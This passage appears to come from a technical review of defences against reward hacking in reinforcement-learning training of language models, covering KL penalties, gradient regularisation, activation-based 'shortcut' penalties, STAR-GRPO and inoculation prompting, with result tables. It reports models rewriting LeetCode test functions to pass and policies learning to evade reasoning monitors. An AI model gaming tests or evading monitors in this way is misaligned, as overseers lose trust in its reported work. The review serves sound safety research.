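Using a KL penalty assumes that the reference model rarely hacks and that staying near it is safe. In both *Audit Where Hacks Pay* and the experiments by Wu and Tang, hacking became the dominant behavior in LeetCode despite a KL coefficient of 0.001. Suppressing a hack can require a far larger coefficient.

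A KL penalty strong enough to keep a rare hack rare also holds back a correct solution that starts out equally rare. Suppose the reference model hacks on 1% of its attempts at a prompt and fails on the rest, and a hack earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, without GRPO's normalisation, the best policy multiplies the odds of the hack by e^(1/β). Keeping the hack below 10% then requires a β of at least 0.42, about ten times the coefficient in DeepSeekMath.

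Gradient regularisation penalises the squared length of the reward gradient, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues (2026), as described by Moya and colleagues, found improvements on particular tasks and link these flat regions of the reward to more accurate rewards. Their theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, which does not fit a program that either works or fails.

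Gradient regularisation has no effect on a hack that always passes. If the verifier accepts every response, small changes to the policy do not affect the reward, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the probability of hacks rose under gradient regularisation, as it did under ordinary training.

### Penalising signs of a shortcut inside the model

Wu and Tang look for hacks in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations. In each pair, one sentence describes a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other describes doing the job properly. The average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. In their LeetCode runs, hacks scored much higher along this direction than other rollouts.

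Their method, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of rollouts that score above their group's average, before GRPO computes the advantages. If z is the number of standard deviations above the average, the better of their two versions is

**new reward = reward × (1 − α × sigmoid(z)), if z is above 0**

The sigmoid function turns z into a number between 0 and 1. For z = 1 it is 0.73, so with α = 2 a hack that earned 3.5 now earns −1.6, below the 0.5 of an ordinary failure. With α = 1 it would earn 0.94, more than the failure, so the model could still gain by hacking. Only the larger value reliably puts hacks below failures, as the reflected penalty does. This may be why the hack rate of Phi-4-mini-instruct was 84% with α = 1 and 25% with α = 2.

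The table shows results on the LeetCode test set. The model could still rewrite the tests when its hack rate was measured, but not when its accuracy was measured.

| Model | Hack rate, no intervention | Hack rate, modified | Accuracy, no intervention | Accuracy, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
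| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

Hacking fell sharply but did not disappear. Accuracy for the first two models stayed below the 15.2% and 6.8% they reached when trained without the loophole. A simpler penalty, based on another language model's judgement, did nearly as well, with hack rates of 31.6% and 23.6% for the same models.

The method assumes that hacks look like shortcuts to the model itself. This assumption held for rewritten test functions, the only hack in the study. An honest program can also score above its group's average and lose its reward, although this did little harm in runs without a loophole. The policy might learn hacks that score low, as policies have learned to evade monitors that read their reasoning.

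Wu and Tang write that they take the score from the last token of the prompt, but this cannot be right as written, because that token's activations are the same for every rollout in a group. All the scores would be equal and the penalty would never apply, so anyone reproducing the method should check the code first.

### Giving less weight to disputed scores

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each rollout twice and gives it less weight if the training score is much higher than the second score, called the anchor. In the paper's medical experiment, a rollout keeps its full weight until the difference reaches about 0.16. The weight falls to 0.49 at a difference of 0.2 and to 0.07 at 0.3.

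The weight first limits how much a suspicious reward can shift the group's average, so that an inflated score does not make the other rollouts look worse than they are. It then shrinks the suspicious rollout's own advantage. If the scores disagree for the whole group, the whole update shrinks. In the medical experiment, a rollout with a disputed high score could still receive a positive advantage, so the method slowed the hack but did not push the policy away from it.

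In that experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to answer health questions. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward by grading the answers against a rubric, and a Gemini model provided the anchor by grading them without the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in the training, judged the results.

| | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training grader | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
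| Criteria credited by the training grader but not by the judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The independent score rose while the training score fell slightly, as a developer would hope. But the training grader still gave much higher scores than the judge, so the method removed only a modest part of the problem.

In a second experiment, a mismatch between two vocabularies let the policy earn high rewards for text that the reward model misread. STAR-GRPO avoided this, but it also trained on the score of the correctly converted text. That change repaired the scoring process, so the result is weak evidence of whether the weighting helps.

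The method relies on a hack raising one scorer's score more than the other's. Tian and colleagues prove that if a hack raises both scores by the same amount, no test based on their difference can detect it. This would happen if the scorers were two language models that both overrate confident answers.

### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

Inoculation prompting tells the model in the training prompt that exploiting the reward is acceptable. In experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, this largely removed the broader misalignment that came with reward hacking, but not the hacking itself.

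The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking its instructions learns to be the kind of model that breaks instructions, which affects its behavior elsewhere. If the instructions allow the hack, the model can be rewarded for it without learning this. Wu and Tang cite Tan and colleagues (2025), who claim more broadly, in their paper's title, that eliciting a trait during training can suppress it at test time.

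Inoculation prompting requires the developer to suspect a loophole before the model learns to use it, because the instruction has to be in the prompt during training. It also doesn't fix the verifier, which still accepts hacks. It is therefore best used as a precaution against loopholes that nobody has found yet, alongside audits and repairs for known ones.
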